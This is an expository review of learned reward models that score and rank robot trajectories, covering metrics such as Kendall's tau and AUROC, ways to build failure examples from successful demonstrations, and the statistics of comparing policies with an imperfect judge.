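# Learned reward models as substitutes for human labels and physical trials in ranking robot trajectories

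## Robot trajectories and the ways of scoring them

A robot reward model is a learned model that takes a record of a robot's behaviour and a description of the task, and returns a score meant to reflect how well the behaviour accomplishes the task. Robotics researchers use these scores to rank trajectories when there are too many for people to watch and, increasingly, to rank trajectories that no robot has carried out. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 114 methods that draw on large pretrained models, whose outputs range from a probability of success to an estimate of the seconds left until completion.

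### From instruction to verdict

A robot trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. One such task is opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, which *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran both in simulation and on a Franka Research 3 arm. The arm runs a policy, a model that turns camera images, and usually an instruction, into actions. Modern policies tend to output a short chunk of movements at a time. As *FoveaVLA* (2026) describes, the controller may execute only the first few movements before the policy computes a new chunk from fresh images. This repeats until the drawer is open or time runs out. Trajectories can also come from a simulator, or from a predictive model that generates them as video.

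A physical trial consists of an attempt on real hardware and the work of resetting the scene afterwards. Resetting a drawer takes little work, because somebody only has to push it back to where it was, but it has to be done after every attempt. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI* that real attempts require time, equipment, energy and often human supervision. They add that a failed attempt can break something or end in a position from which the robot's plan cannot recover.

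Luo and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the middle drawer opens by at least 54 mm, which a simulator can measure directly. Most real cabinets have no sensor for this, so a person watches the video and records the outcome. Some failures are obvious, such as when the gripper closes on air. In others, the robot smoothly opens the upper drawer instead. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. These failures are hard to score correctly with a learned model because the video looks almost the same as a success except for which drawer moves.

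Two kinds of pretrained model appear throughout this work. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text and can answer questions about pictures or video. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, built on a VLM, that outputs robot actions. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters (Kadam, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes π0.5, a VLA from April 2025, as still a common base for further training. The drawer policy in *CriticHack* is much smaller and handles only the drawer task.

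VLMs are also used to score trajectories. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) and *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) both build their reward models on Qwen3-VL, an open VLM. A judge is a VLM that takes a video of an attempt and assesses whether, or how far, the task succeeded.

Much of the demand for verdicts comes from reinforcement learning. A policy makes an attempt, receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards,

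V^π = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ],

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. On real robots the reward often arrives only once, at the end: 1 if the drawer is open, 0 if it is not. One training run in *CriticHack* took 5,040 simulated attempts, and each needed a reward. A person who spent 20 seconds on each video would need 28 hours for that single run. The traditional way round this, as Lee and colleagues describe it, is a hand-written reward function that engineers tune by trial and error, and that work starts again with the next task.

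### Replacing the label and replacing the trial

A reward model can replace the person who labels a robot's attempt at a task, or the physical attempt itself. The first substitution saves labeling time and the second saves robot time, and they fail in different ways.

When a reward model replaces human labels, the robot still performs the task in front of a camera. The reward model, instead of a person, scores the video, which reduces the human attention required. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer to train a policy on a real arm, the model determined when an attempt had succeeded, and people stepped in only to reset the scene. Because the score is based on a recording of a real attempt, anyone who doubts it can check the video, provided the camera captured the relevant part of the scene.

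When a learned model replaces the physical trial as well as the human label, the robot does not move, so there is no real outcome to score. An action verifier is a reward model that scores candidate actions before the robot executes any of them. It uses the current image, the instruction and the proposed movement, and its score is in effect a forecast. The alternative is to generate an outcome. A world model, a learned model that predicts what would follow if the robot took given actions, produces a video, and a judge scores the video.

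Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker* that evaluating a generated video of an attempt requires judging both whether the task succeeds in the video and whether the real attempt would have ended the same way. If the drawer slides open on screen when the real gripper would have slipped, the policy looks better than it is. A judge can misread a predicted video in all the ways it can misread a recorded one, and the prediction adds errors that can be caught only by running the real trial.

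Wan and colleagues surveyed roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour and concluded that verdicts become less credible as they require fewer resources and come earlier and more often. This conclusion is more an interpretation of a varied literature than a measurement on one scale, but it fits the two substitutions, since the one that saves more resources also rests on weaker evidence.

### Four uses of a ranking

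The same survey names four places where such scores enter robot learning, and they put quite different strains on the score.

One use of ranking is choosing an action. The policy proposes several chunks of movement for the drawer, an action verifier ranks them, and the arm executes the top one. This always replaces several physical trials, because the arm never tries the rejected candidates. The ranking also has to be fast enough for the arm to keep working.

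When a reward model is used to filter data, it usually replaces human labels. A laboratory may have thousands of recorded attempts of mixed quality and want only the good ones for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded behaviour. Liang and colleagues used Robometer this way to pull the 100 segments most relevant to a given instruction from a collection of unannotated recordings.

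In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward. The robot, real or simulated, still attempts the task, but the reward model supplies the number that would otherwise come from a person or a hand-written function. If the attempts take place inside a world model, the score also replaces physical trials.

Trajectory scores can also be used to rank policies. An evaluator scores many recorded or predicted trajectories from each policy and averages the scores. Averaging partly cancels random errors in single scores, but not systematic ones. For example, if one policy often opens the wrong drawer and the reward model gives it credit for that, the policy will rank higher than it should.

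How good the score has to be depends on which of these it is used for. Liang and colleagues observe in their survey that only the order matters for choosing and filtering, so a model that scores everything too high by the same amount does no harm. Training is the most demanding use, because the policy optimises against the score and drifts towards whatever behaviour the score overrates. Their rule is that the required fidelity grows with the optimisation pressure a decision puts on the reward. Thousands of training attempts apply far more of that pressure than picking the best of a handful of candidates.

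### Kinds of score

The simplest score is binary and records only whether the task succeeded. Binary scores are easy to interpret but ignore most of the trajectory. An attempt that opens the drawer by 50 mm and one that never touches the cabinet both score zero. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success signal at the end cannot show whether a given action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work.

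A progress score is a graded estimate of how much of the task the robot has completed. Some models give one for every frame, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues grade only the final state, from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

A preference is a judgement that one of two trajectories is better, but not by how much. People often find a comparison easier to give than a number. A model can turn many preferences into one score per trajectory, but these scores only rank the trajectories, and a gap of 0.2 does not correspond to a number of millimetres that a drawer has opened. Robometer returns progress and success for each frame of a video, and a preference when it receives two videos.

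### Measuring agreement on five attempts

Researchers test a reward model by comparing its scores with a reference, usually human grades or a simulator's record. In an invented example, a person and a reward model each grade the same five attempts at the middle drawer from 1 to 5, and grades of 4 and 5 count as success.

| Attempt | What happens | Human grade | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The middle drawer opens fully | 5 | 5 |
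| B | The middle drawer opens 60 mm | 4 | 3 |
| C | The middle drawer opens 30 mm | 3 | 2 |
| D | The gripper tugs at the middle handle and the drawer barely moves | 2 | 1 |
| E | The upper drawer opens | 1 | 4 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's grade and the person's, here (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 5 = 1.2. A value below 1 means that the two grades differ by less than one grade on average. The measure reflects the size of the errors and may not show whether the model ranks the attempts correctly. For example, a model that marked every attempt one grade too low would have an error of 1 but still rank the attempts perfectly.

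Rank correlation measures order alone, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Kendall's tau, the usual version in this field, looks at every pair of trajectories and asks whether the two rankings agree on which is better:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five attempts make ten pairs. The model's order matches the person's for seven and differs for three (E against B, C and D), so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. In the variant called tau-a, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. In their survey, Liang and colleagues measured tau-a on the final scores of real-robot videos. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model tested, scored 0.695, and Robometer scored 0.473. Without ties, 0.695 would mean that about 85% of pairs were in the right order.

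AUROC only requires trajectories to be divided into successes and failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The two successes and three failures above make six pairs. A scores above all three failures, while B scores above C and D but below E. The success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

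That respectable figure hides the model's one flaw. When successes are compared only with wrong-object failures, they win one comparison out of two, which is chance. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in actual rollouts of their drawer policy, where Robometer separated successes from failures in general with an AUROC of 0.850, but from wrong-object failures with an AUROC of only 0.539. The overall score was high because most of the failures were easy to distinguish from successes.

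The remaining two measures depend on a cut-off, the score an attempt needs to count as a success. A false positive is a failed attempt that the model scores as a success, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it scores as a failure. With the cut-off at 4, E is a false positive and B is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of failures that the model passes, here 1/3, and the false negative rate is the share of successes that it rejects, here 1/2. Lowering the cut-off to 3 passes B but still passes E, and raising it to 5 rejects E but still rejects B. No cut-off corrects both errors, because the model scores E above B. In one of Luo and colleagues' drawer tests, the success check from Robometer's own training recipe passed 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

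The effect of a judge's error rate also depends on how often the policy succeeds. The drawer policy in *CriticHack* succeeded in about 17% of simulated attempts before any training on rewards. A judge that mislabeled 10% of its successes and 10% of its failures would pass roughly 15 successes and 8 failures out of every 100 attempts, so about a third of the attempts labeled successful would be failures. If the policy nearly always succeeded, the same judge would pass almost no failures.

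The five attempts also show why no single measure can determine whether a reward model is good enough. A system that only has to pick the best of the five correctly picks A, so E's score does not affect the choice. If A is removed, the same system picks E, the attempt with the wrong drawer.

### Early history

Learning a reward from human judgements, so that people need not score everything, predates the current models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward model to their choices. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to train new behaviours such as a backflip. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse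 Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked in advance and so needs no human feedback during training. The resulting policies often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

Both methods needed a new reward model for each task. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, tried to use one recipe for many tasks by asking a VLM whether the robot had successfully followed the instruction. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter VLM from DeepMind, separately for a simulated household, real robot manipulation and videos of people. In the household and robot tasks, the fine-tuned models handled unfamiliar wording or camera views better than purpose-built detectors did, but the videos of people remained hard. Human raters still supplied the labels, and the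 household detector alone was trained on 546,887 trajectories.

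## How a reward model learns to rank without new human labels

Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million attempts on real robots, consists of demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues gave every episode they took from it the top grade of 5. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) attribute this to imitation learning, which copies whatever the data contains, so laboratories filter out failed attempts before they release a dataset. Collecting failures on purpose takes robot time and can damage the hardware.

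Successes can also be labelled without human grading. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each video in a mix of 24 data sources and labelled them from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, on the assumption that later frames show more progress. But a model can fit these labels by learning what the end of a video tends to look like. Every training video ends at 1.0, so the model is never trained to give a low score to an attempt that runs its full length but fails, for example by leaving a drawer shut.

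Elapsed time is a poor label even for successes if the task has no fixed duration. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*, built a reward model for folding T-shirts, where flattening the shirt can take a few movements or many. With labels based on elapsed time, a fully flattened shirt could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8. They had annotators mark where each stage of the task begins and ends, and gave each stage a fixed part of the scale. A frame that is a fraction u of the way through stage k gets the label

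y = P_(k−1) + a_k · u,

where a_k is the average share of the time that stage k takes and P_(k−1) is the total share of the stages before it. If grabbing the shirt takes 10% of the time on average and flattening it takes 50%, a flattened shirt always gets 0.6. This makes the labels consistent, but they still describe only attempts that worked.

### Turning one success into several failures

The usual remedy is to create failure examples from recordings of successes. Suppose a ten-second video shows a robot arm opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. The table shows how that one video can become six training examples. The video and labels are invented, but the grades follow RoboReward's rubric.

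| Change | Video | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All ten seconds | Open the middle drawer | Grade 5 |
| New instruction | All ten seconds | Open the upper drawer | Grade 1 |
| New instruction | All ten seconds | Open the middle drawer and put the cup in it | Grade 3 |
| Cut short | First six seconds, when the drawer has barely moved | Open the middle drawer | Grade 2 |
| Run backwards | All ten seconds, then back to second four | Open the middle drawer | Progress rises to 1 and falls to 0.4; worse than the original |
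| Paired with another task | The original and a video of the arm wiping a table | Open the middle drawer | The original is better; the wiping video gets 0 progress |

Changing the instruction paired with a video can produce an example of a wrong-object failure without recording a new one. Lee and colleagues call this counterfactual relabelling. In their example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot. The same video counts as partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and as no success if it was to clean the pot. Because the video is the same each time, a model can grade it correctly only by using the instruction.

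Cutting the video short changes the final state but keeps the instruction. This produces attempts that were going well but stopped too early, which is a common but mild failure.

Reversing video of a successful attempt can make the robot appear to undo its progress. Liang and colleagues pick three moments in the video, play it from the first to the third and then reverse it to the second, so that a drawer, for example, opens and then slides partly shut. Each frame keeps the progress label from its original position, so the labels rise and then fall. Other clips run entirely in reverse. Reversal suits some tasks better than others. A drawer sliding shut looks much the same whether a robot arm pushed it or the video was reversed, but a reversed video of nuts being poured onto a plate shows them flying back up into the cup, which would not happen in a real robot's failed attempt.

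Testing a reward model only on successes can hide the benefit of training it on rewound clips. Chen and colleagues trained SARM with and without them. The two versions were almost equally accurate on held-out demonstrations, with a mean squared error of 0.009 with the clips and 0.008 without. Both versions then sorted 36 real robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. The version trained on rewound clips got 35 right. The other got 30 right, and all six of its mistakes were on attempts that had partly or completely failed.

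A video can be paired with an attempt at another task without any editing. Liang and colleagues pick one of the two instructions at random and label the video that matches it as the better one. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so that the model cannot rely on the look of a particular laboratory. But wiping a table is easy to tell from opening a drawer, so such pairs may do little to teach the model to recognise near misses. This could partly explain why Robometer did so badly on wrong-object failures in *CriticHack*, although its training data also includes RoboReward's relabelled videos.

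### RoboReward's pipeline

Relabelling is meant to remove manual labour, so Lee and colleagues used two models to write the new instructions for each video. One was GPT-5 mini, which accepts images, and the other was a small text-only version of Qwen3.

Qwen3 first corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction. GPT-5 mini then receives one frame per second of the video and describes the objects, the robot's movements and the final state. It uses this description to plan four new instructions for which the same video would earn grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The grade is 1 if the robot handles the wrong object, and 4 if it misses only a minor requirement. Qwen3 writes the instructions one at a time, in fewer than 25 words each. Finally, GPT-5 mini checks the grades against the video and the rubric, and a set that fails goes back for another try. Clipped videos go through the same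 kind of check.

The pipeline is too slow to grade attempts while a robot is training, so Lee and colleagues train a smaller model on its output to give a grade in one step. The training set contains 45,072 graded examples. People rather than language models graded 7,337 of these (about 16%) for RoboArena, a project in which they run policies on real robots in many places and score each attempt from 0 to 100.

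When Lee and colleagues retrained their 4-billion-parameter model without the manufactured failures, its mean absolute error on their benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. Leaving out only the clipped videos raised the error to 1.075. The base model, which had no reward training, has an error of 1.032, so training on RoboArena plus only successes from the other sources made the model worse. It probably learned to give a 5 to anything that looked like Open X-Embodiment.

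Training on manufactured failures made almost no difference on the RoboArena part of the benchmark, where the failures are real. The error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are enough for that robot but do not carry over to others. This is plausible, but the benchmark cannot really confirm it, because its failures outside RoboArena come from the same pipeline as the training data. A model trained on relabelled and clipped videos is therefore tested on the same kind of failure it was trained on. The ablation shows that manufactured failures help a model recognise more manufactured failures across many robots and scenes. Whether they also help with real failures on those robots remains open, and the RoboArena scores cannot settle it because both versions of the model had trained on real RoboArena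 failures.

### Learning from pairs

A score has to mean the same thing in every task and laboratory, while a comparison only has to rank two videos correctly. Halfway through a failed attempt, a robot may have made progress and then lost it, so it is hard to decide what progress score it should get. Ranking the attempt below a successful one is much safer.

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each trajectory a score s and assumes that the chance of A being better than B depends only on the difference between their scores:

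P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

When two trajectories have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being the better one. A lead of 1 raises the leader's probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training makes the known comparisons as probable as possible by minimising −log P over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 if the better trajectory leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training therefore corrects the model most on pairs in the wrong order, and very little on pairs it already separates by a wide margin.

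In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) use a loss of this form because they consider the order of rewards more meaningful than their size. They note that doubling every reward or shifting it by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. Their pairs come from simulated tasks, where the simulator computes the true reward. An expert controller completes each task, and the robot then moves randomly, which may undo the result. This is meant to fix a weakness they see in models built on demonstrations, which tie the reward to one way of doing the task and leave it undefined in states the demonstrations don't cover. However, the method needs a working reward function for each simulated task.

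Pairs can be cheaper still for an action verifier, where the candidate closer to an expert's action can count as the better one.

### Robometer's three losses

Robometer also learns from pairs of videos. Liang and colleagues put both videos into one input, so that the network can compare them directly, and train it to pick the one that shows the task done better. A Bradley-Terry model instead scores each video separately and combines the two scores only in the loss. On unfamiliar scenes, the version with joint input reached a tau of 0.643, and the Bradley-Terry version they trained for comparison reached 0.325.

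The full training objective adds three losses with equal weight:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ.

- The preference loss L_pref penalises the model for choosing the wrong video of the two.
- The progress loss L_prog applies to the first video. In a successful demonstration, frame t of T has the target t/T. The model spreads its prediction over ten bins between 0 and 1, and the average of the bins gives the score.
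- The success loss L_succ penalises wrong answers about whether the task is complete at a given frame. It skips frames just before completion, where the answer is often unclear from the picture.

A failed attempt that nobody has scored gets no progress target, but it can still serve as the worse attempt in a pair. This lets Liang and colleagues use recordings that they would have to leave out if they trained on progress alone.

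If failed attempts tend to run until time is up, a model trained to compare videos can do well by preferring the shorter one. Liang and colleagues therefore reduce both videos to eight frames, evenly spaced between a randomly chosen start and end, so that the model cannot judge quality by length.

After training, Liang and colleagues rank attempts using only the progress score at the last frame of each video. The comparisons still help because all three losses train the same underlying network.

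The training set, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. Most are demonstrations. About 140,000 trajectories (13%) come from datasets that include failed or poor attempts, and roughly 102,000 of those come from simulators. Some of the simulated failures were made by replaying a demonstration with random noise added to every action. The other 38,000 or so, less than 4% of the total, come from real-robot datasets of mixed quality, and not all of them are failures. Their labels are not always reliable. In one of these datasets, a VLM had labeled which attempts succeeded, and Liang and colleagues used a second VLM to filter out 45% of the trajectories.

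They then tested how much each ingredient contributes, on attempts recorded at three universities in scenes that none of the training data contained:

| Training | Tau between attempts | Correlation with frame order, successes only | Average gap in final score between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

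If there were no ties, these tau values would mean that the model ordered about 65%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The version in the middle row was trained without failed attempts, so its gain over progress-only training came from comparisons that Liang and colleagues built from successful ones. The correlation with frame order barely changed, so the three versions would have seemed equally good if tested only on successful videos.

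In a second test, Liang and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time from the full recipe. Removing rewound videos, which require no failed attempts, lowered tau the most, from 0.64 to 0.48. Tau fell to 0.56 without pairs from different tasks, and to about 0.59 without pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task.

The manufactured pairs are not enough on their own, however. When Liang and colleagues used the preference and progress losses to train a 500-million-parameter network without a VLM's general training, it ranked attempts no better than chance, with a tau of 0.01. Much of the finished model's knowledge of objects and instructions evidently comes from Qwen3-VL.

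### Asking a frozen model

Another option is to skip reward training and prompt the VLM directly, relying on what it has already learned. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives a VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate how far the task has progressed in each. The frames are shuffled because, if they were in order, the model could output rising numbers without using the images.

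GVL works much better with leading commercial models than with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the open models understand the videos well enough but are bad at expressing the answer as a number. Their prompt instead states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether this is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". Repeating this for longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve.

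On 497 successful episodes, the correlation between scores and frame order was 0.32 for GVL and 0.94 for TOPReward, both using the open model Qwen3-VL 8B. When Liang and colleagues used TOPReward to rank different attempts at the same task, its tau was only 0.13. Their set-up may explain some of this, because TOPReward was also worse at ordering frames in their tests (0.40, on other videos and with a slightly different measure). Chen and colleagues report that wrapping the prompt in a chat format can lower the scores considerably. Still, Robometer also showed a large gap between ordering frames and ranking attempts when it was trained on progress alone.

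Chen and colleagues rescale each progress curve so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is close to 1. This makes the curves easy to read, but a failed attempt also peaks near 1, so comparisons between attempts have to use the raw probabilities.

### The case for real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that none of these methods can replace recordings of real robot failures. They tested three reward models: ReWiND, which trains on successes and altered copies of them; GVL, running on GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned on progress labels. They compared the models' rankings with human evaluators' scores from RoboArena. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools, compared with 50% for guessing.

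Most of the errors were scores that were too high. In one video that Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. Tracking progress does not by itself penalize the collision, because the lid did end up closer to the table. Altering a successful video is unlikely to produce this kind of example, because in a real failure the policy reacts to the results of its own mistakes, and a recording of an expert contains no such mistakes.

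Tian and colleagues also tried adding failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures did not significantly improve its agreement with people. Adding videos of those failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and placing, where the mistakes are easy to see. For pouring and tool use, the videos were not enough, and the prompt also had to show how the score should fall during a failed attempt. No person had written such frame-by-frame scores, so they had GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. This brought a gain of about 10%.

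The experiment shows that examples of failure help a frozen model when they come from the tasks under test and their descriptions are distilled from the evaluators' comments on those tasks. The paper claims more than this, but the experiment does not show that training on a large collection of failures would help with new tasks. Robometer's ablation is better evidence for that, since adding failed attempts to the training data improved its ranking in unfamiliar scenes. But most of those attempts came from simulators, and they helped less than the manufactured comparisons did.

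Tian and colleagues answer several objections. One is that VLMs were already trained on many accidents and failures from the internet, but they reply that this material is a poor substitute for robot failures that people have judged. Another is that the real obstacle is missing information, such as contact forces, which cameras don't record. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the human evaluators could judge the same attempts without force sensors. A third proposal is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, so that researchers need not collect more failures. They find this hard with successes alone, because a false positive rate can only be measured on failures.

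Some proponents of hand-written rules would replace learned rewards with checks of formal conditions, such as that the lid never touches the bowl. Tian and colleagues accept that such rules are easier to debug, but point out that the rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world. They see the two approaches as complementary.

Their most practical request is that laboratories stop deleting data from failures that happen anyway during testing and routine use. Keeping this data would cost far less than making robots fail on purpose, and it would probably also capture the errors that matter most, because it would come from policies that people actually run.

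### The human work that remains

All the trained models depend on human work, if only to demonstrate the tasks or program a controller that can demonstrate them. The training methods differ a good deal in how much more human work they need.

| Recipe | What people still do |
|---|---|
| RoboReward | Score the RoboArena attempts; check the test examples |
| Robometer | Score the RoboArena attempts; mark when the task ends in a few videos from each source |
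| SARM | Mark the stages of the task in every training video |
| Large Reward Models | Nothing beyond the demonstrations |
| Rewarding DINO | Write a reward function for each simulated task |
| GVL and TOPReward | Write the prompt |

Robometer needs people to mark the end of the task because operators often keep recording after they have finished. The last frames then show the arm returning to its resting position, and a model that treated the final frame as the moment of success would wrongly learn that this movement is part of the task. Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each source, marked when the task was done, and applied one cut-off to the whole source. This took at most two minutes per source, and they list cut-offs for 36 sources, so the total was little more than an hour for a dataset of a million trajectories. Where the end point varied too much for a single cut-off,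 they used the videos only for comparisons.

SARM's annotators watch each video and record the first and last frame of every stage. They also mark serious mistakes, such as the arm hitting the table hard. Chen and colleagues exclude those videos from training, so the reward model is not trained on the real failures the annotators find.

Testing still takes human time. For RoboReward's benchmark, one reviewer checked each example and rejected it if the grade did not fit the video. Reviewers could see the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which makes checking faster than grading from scratch but may also make them more likely to agree with the model.

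## What theory says about ranking with an imperfect score

We can calculate which of a reward model's errors average out over many attempts, and how much damage the others do when a policy is optimised against the score. Most of the theory comes from medical testing and work on language models, but it applies to robots with few changes. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

### Random errors when comparing policies

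Suppose a judge watches videos of two drawer policies. It passes 70% of successes, which is its sensitivity q₁, and rejects 90% of failures, which is its specificity q₀. For a policy with a true success rate of θ, the judge reports on average

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term counts the successes that the judge passes, and the second counts the failures it passes. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.35 + 0.05 = 40%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.49 + 0.03 = 52%.

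Both figures are too low, but the better policy still comes out ahead. Subtracting one report from the other shows why:

p_A − p_B = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)(θ_A − θ_B).

The first bracket is called Youden's J, and here it equals 0.6. As long as J is positive and the same for both policies, the judge shrinks the gap but can't reverse it, and enough attempts will reveal the right order.

The smaller gap takes more attempts to detect. The number needed is proportional to the variance of the results divided by the square of the gap. With perfect labels this is (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.20² = 11.5, and with the judge it is (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.12² = 34, about three times as many. A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 90 attempts per policy with perfect labels and about 267 with the judge. If the attempts come from a simulator, the extra ones may not matter. If they are physical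 trials, having a person label 180 videos saves roughly 350 trials, so replacing the human labels would not be worthwhile.

Medical researchers face the same problem when software reads patients' outcomes from their records. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a trial with 2,512 participants that could detect a difference as small as 5.4 percentage points with perfect labels. If the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the smallest detectable difference is larger but still under 10 points.

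A judge can rank policies in the right order and still misreport their success rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. Overrating changes to underrating at a true success rate of (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 25% for the judge above. That judge would give a policy that succeeds 17% of the time a rate of about 20%.

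### Errors that favour one policy

More attempts help only if the judge makes the same errors on both policies. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study.

Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 50%. The judge passes 70% of successes from either policy, but it also passes 5% of A's failures and 40% of B's. Policy A then scores 42% + 2% = 44% and policy B scores 35% + 20% = 55%, so the judge ranks the worse policy higher.

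This can happen even if the judge treats both policies the same way. Suppose it passes 80% of failures in which the robot opens the wrong drawer and 5% of all other failures. If A never opens the wrong drawer, the judge rejects 95% of its failures. If slightly less than half of B's failures involve the wrong drawer, the judge rejects only 60% of them. So a specificity measured on one policy's attempts may not apply to a policy that fails in other ways.

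With 100 attempts per policy, A would still come out ahead about 6% of the time by luck. With 1,000 attempts it practically never would, so extra data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. It also takes much less than a specificity of 60% to reverse the order. With f for the share of failures that the judge passes, B overtakes A when

f_B(1 − θ_B) − f_A(1 − θ_A) > q₁(θ_A − θ_B),

and in this example that happens once the judge passes more than 18% of B's failures.

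*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But in the raw verdicts of two judges, Gemma was 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges' Youden's J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points.

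Even a better judge can be wrong about near-ties. In mathematics the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but Gemma trailed by 4.6 and 3.8 points in the raw verdicts, again with intervals that excluded zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that intervals based on raw verdicts almost always contained the true value for some combinations of judge and model, and never did for others.

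### Picking the best of N

When a robot chooses one of several candidate actions, only the quality of the winner matters. Suppose that quality and score both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the quality of a candidate with score s is

quality = ρ · s + √(1 − ρ²) · e,

where e is random and independent of the score. Choosing the highest score has no effect on e, which averages zero. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore ρ times the expected value of the highest score.

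*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a formula for the expected value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx, where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative distribution function. For N = 16, picking the trajectory with the highest score therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations of true quality on average if the score is perfect, and 0.88 if its correlation with true quality is 0.5.

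That gain is large for such a weak score, since a correlation of 0.5 puts only two thirds of pairs in the right order (a Kendall's tau of 0.33). But each additional candidate adds less. At the same correlation, the gain is 0.51 for 4 candidates, 0.88 for 16 and 1.25 for 100. It would take nearly 3,000 candidates to match the gain a perfect score gives with 16. The gain also scales with how much the candidates differ, so it is small when choosing among 16 nearly identical movements.

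### Errors among the highest scores

In the normal case, more candidates never hurt. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out when they do. They sort candidates by score and write Q(u) for the average true quality at quantile u, where u = 1 is the top. The expected quality of the best of N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

The factor N u^(N−1) puts most of the weight near the top of the score distribution. With 16 candidates, half of all winners come from the top 4%, and with 64, from about the top 1%. A reward model that is accurate almost everywhere can still pick badly if its errors fall in this top range.

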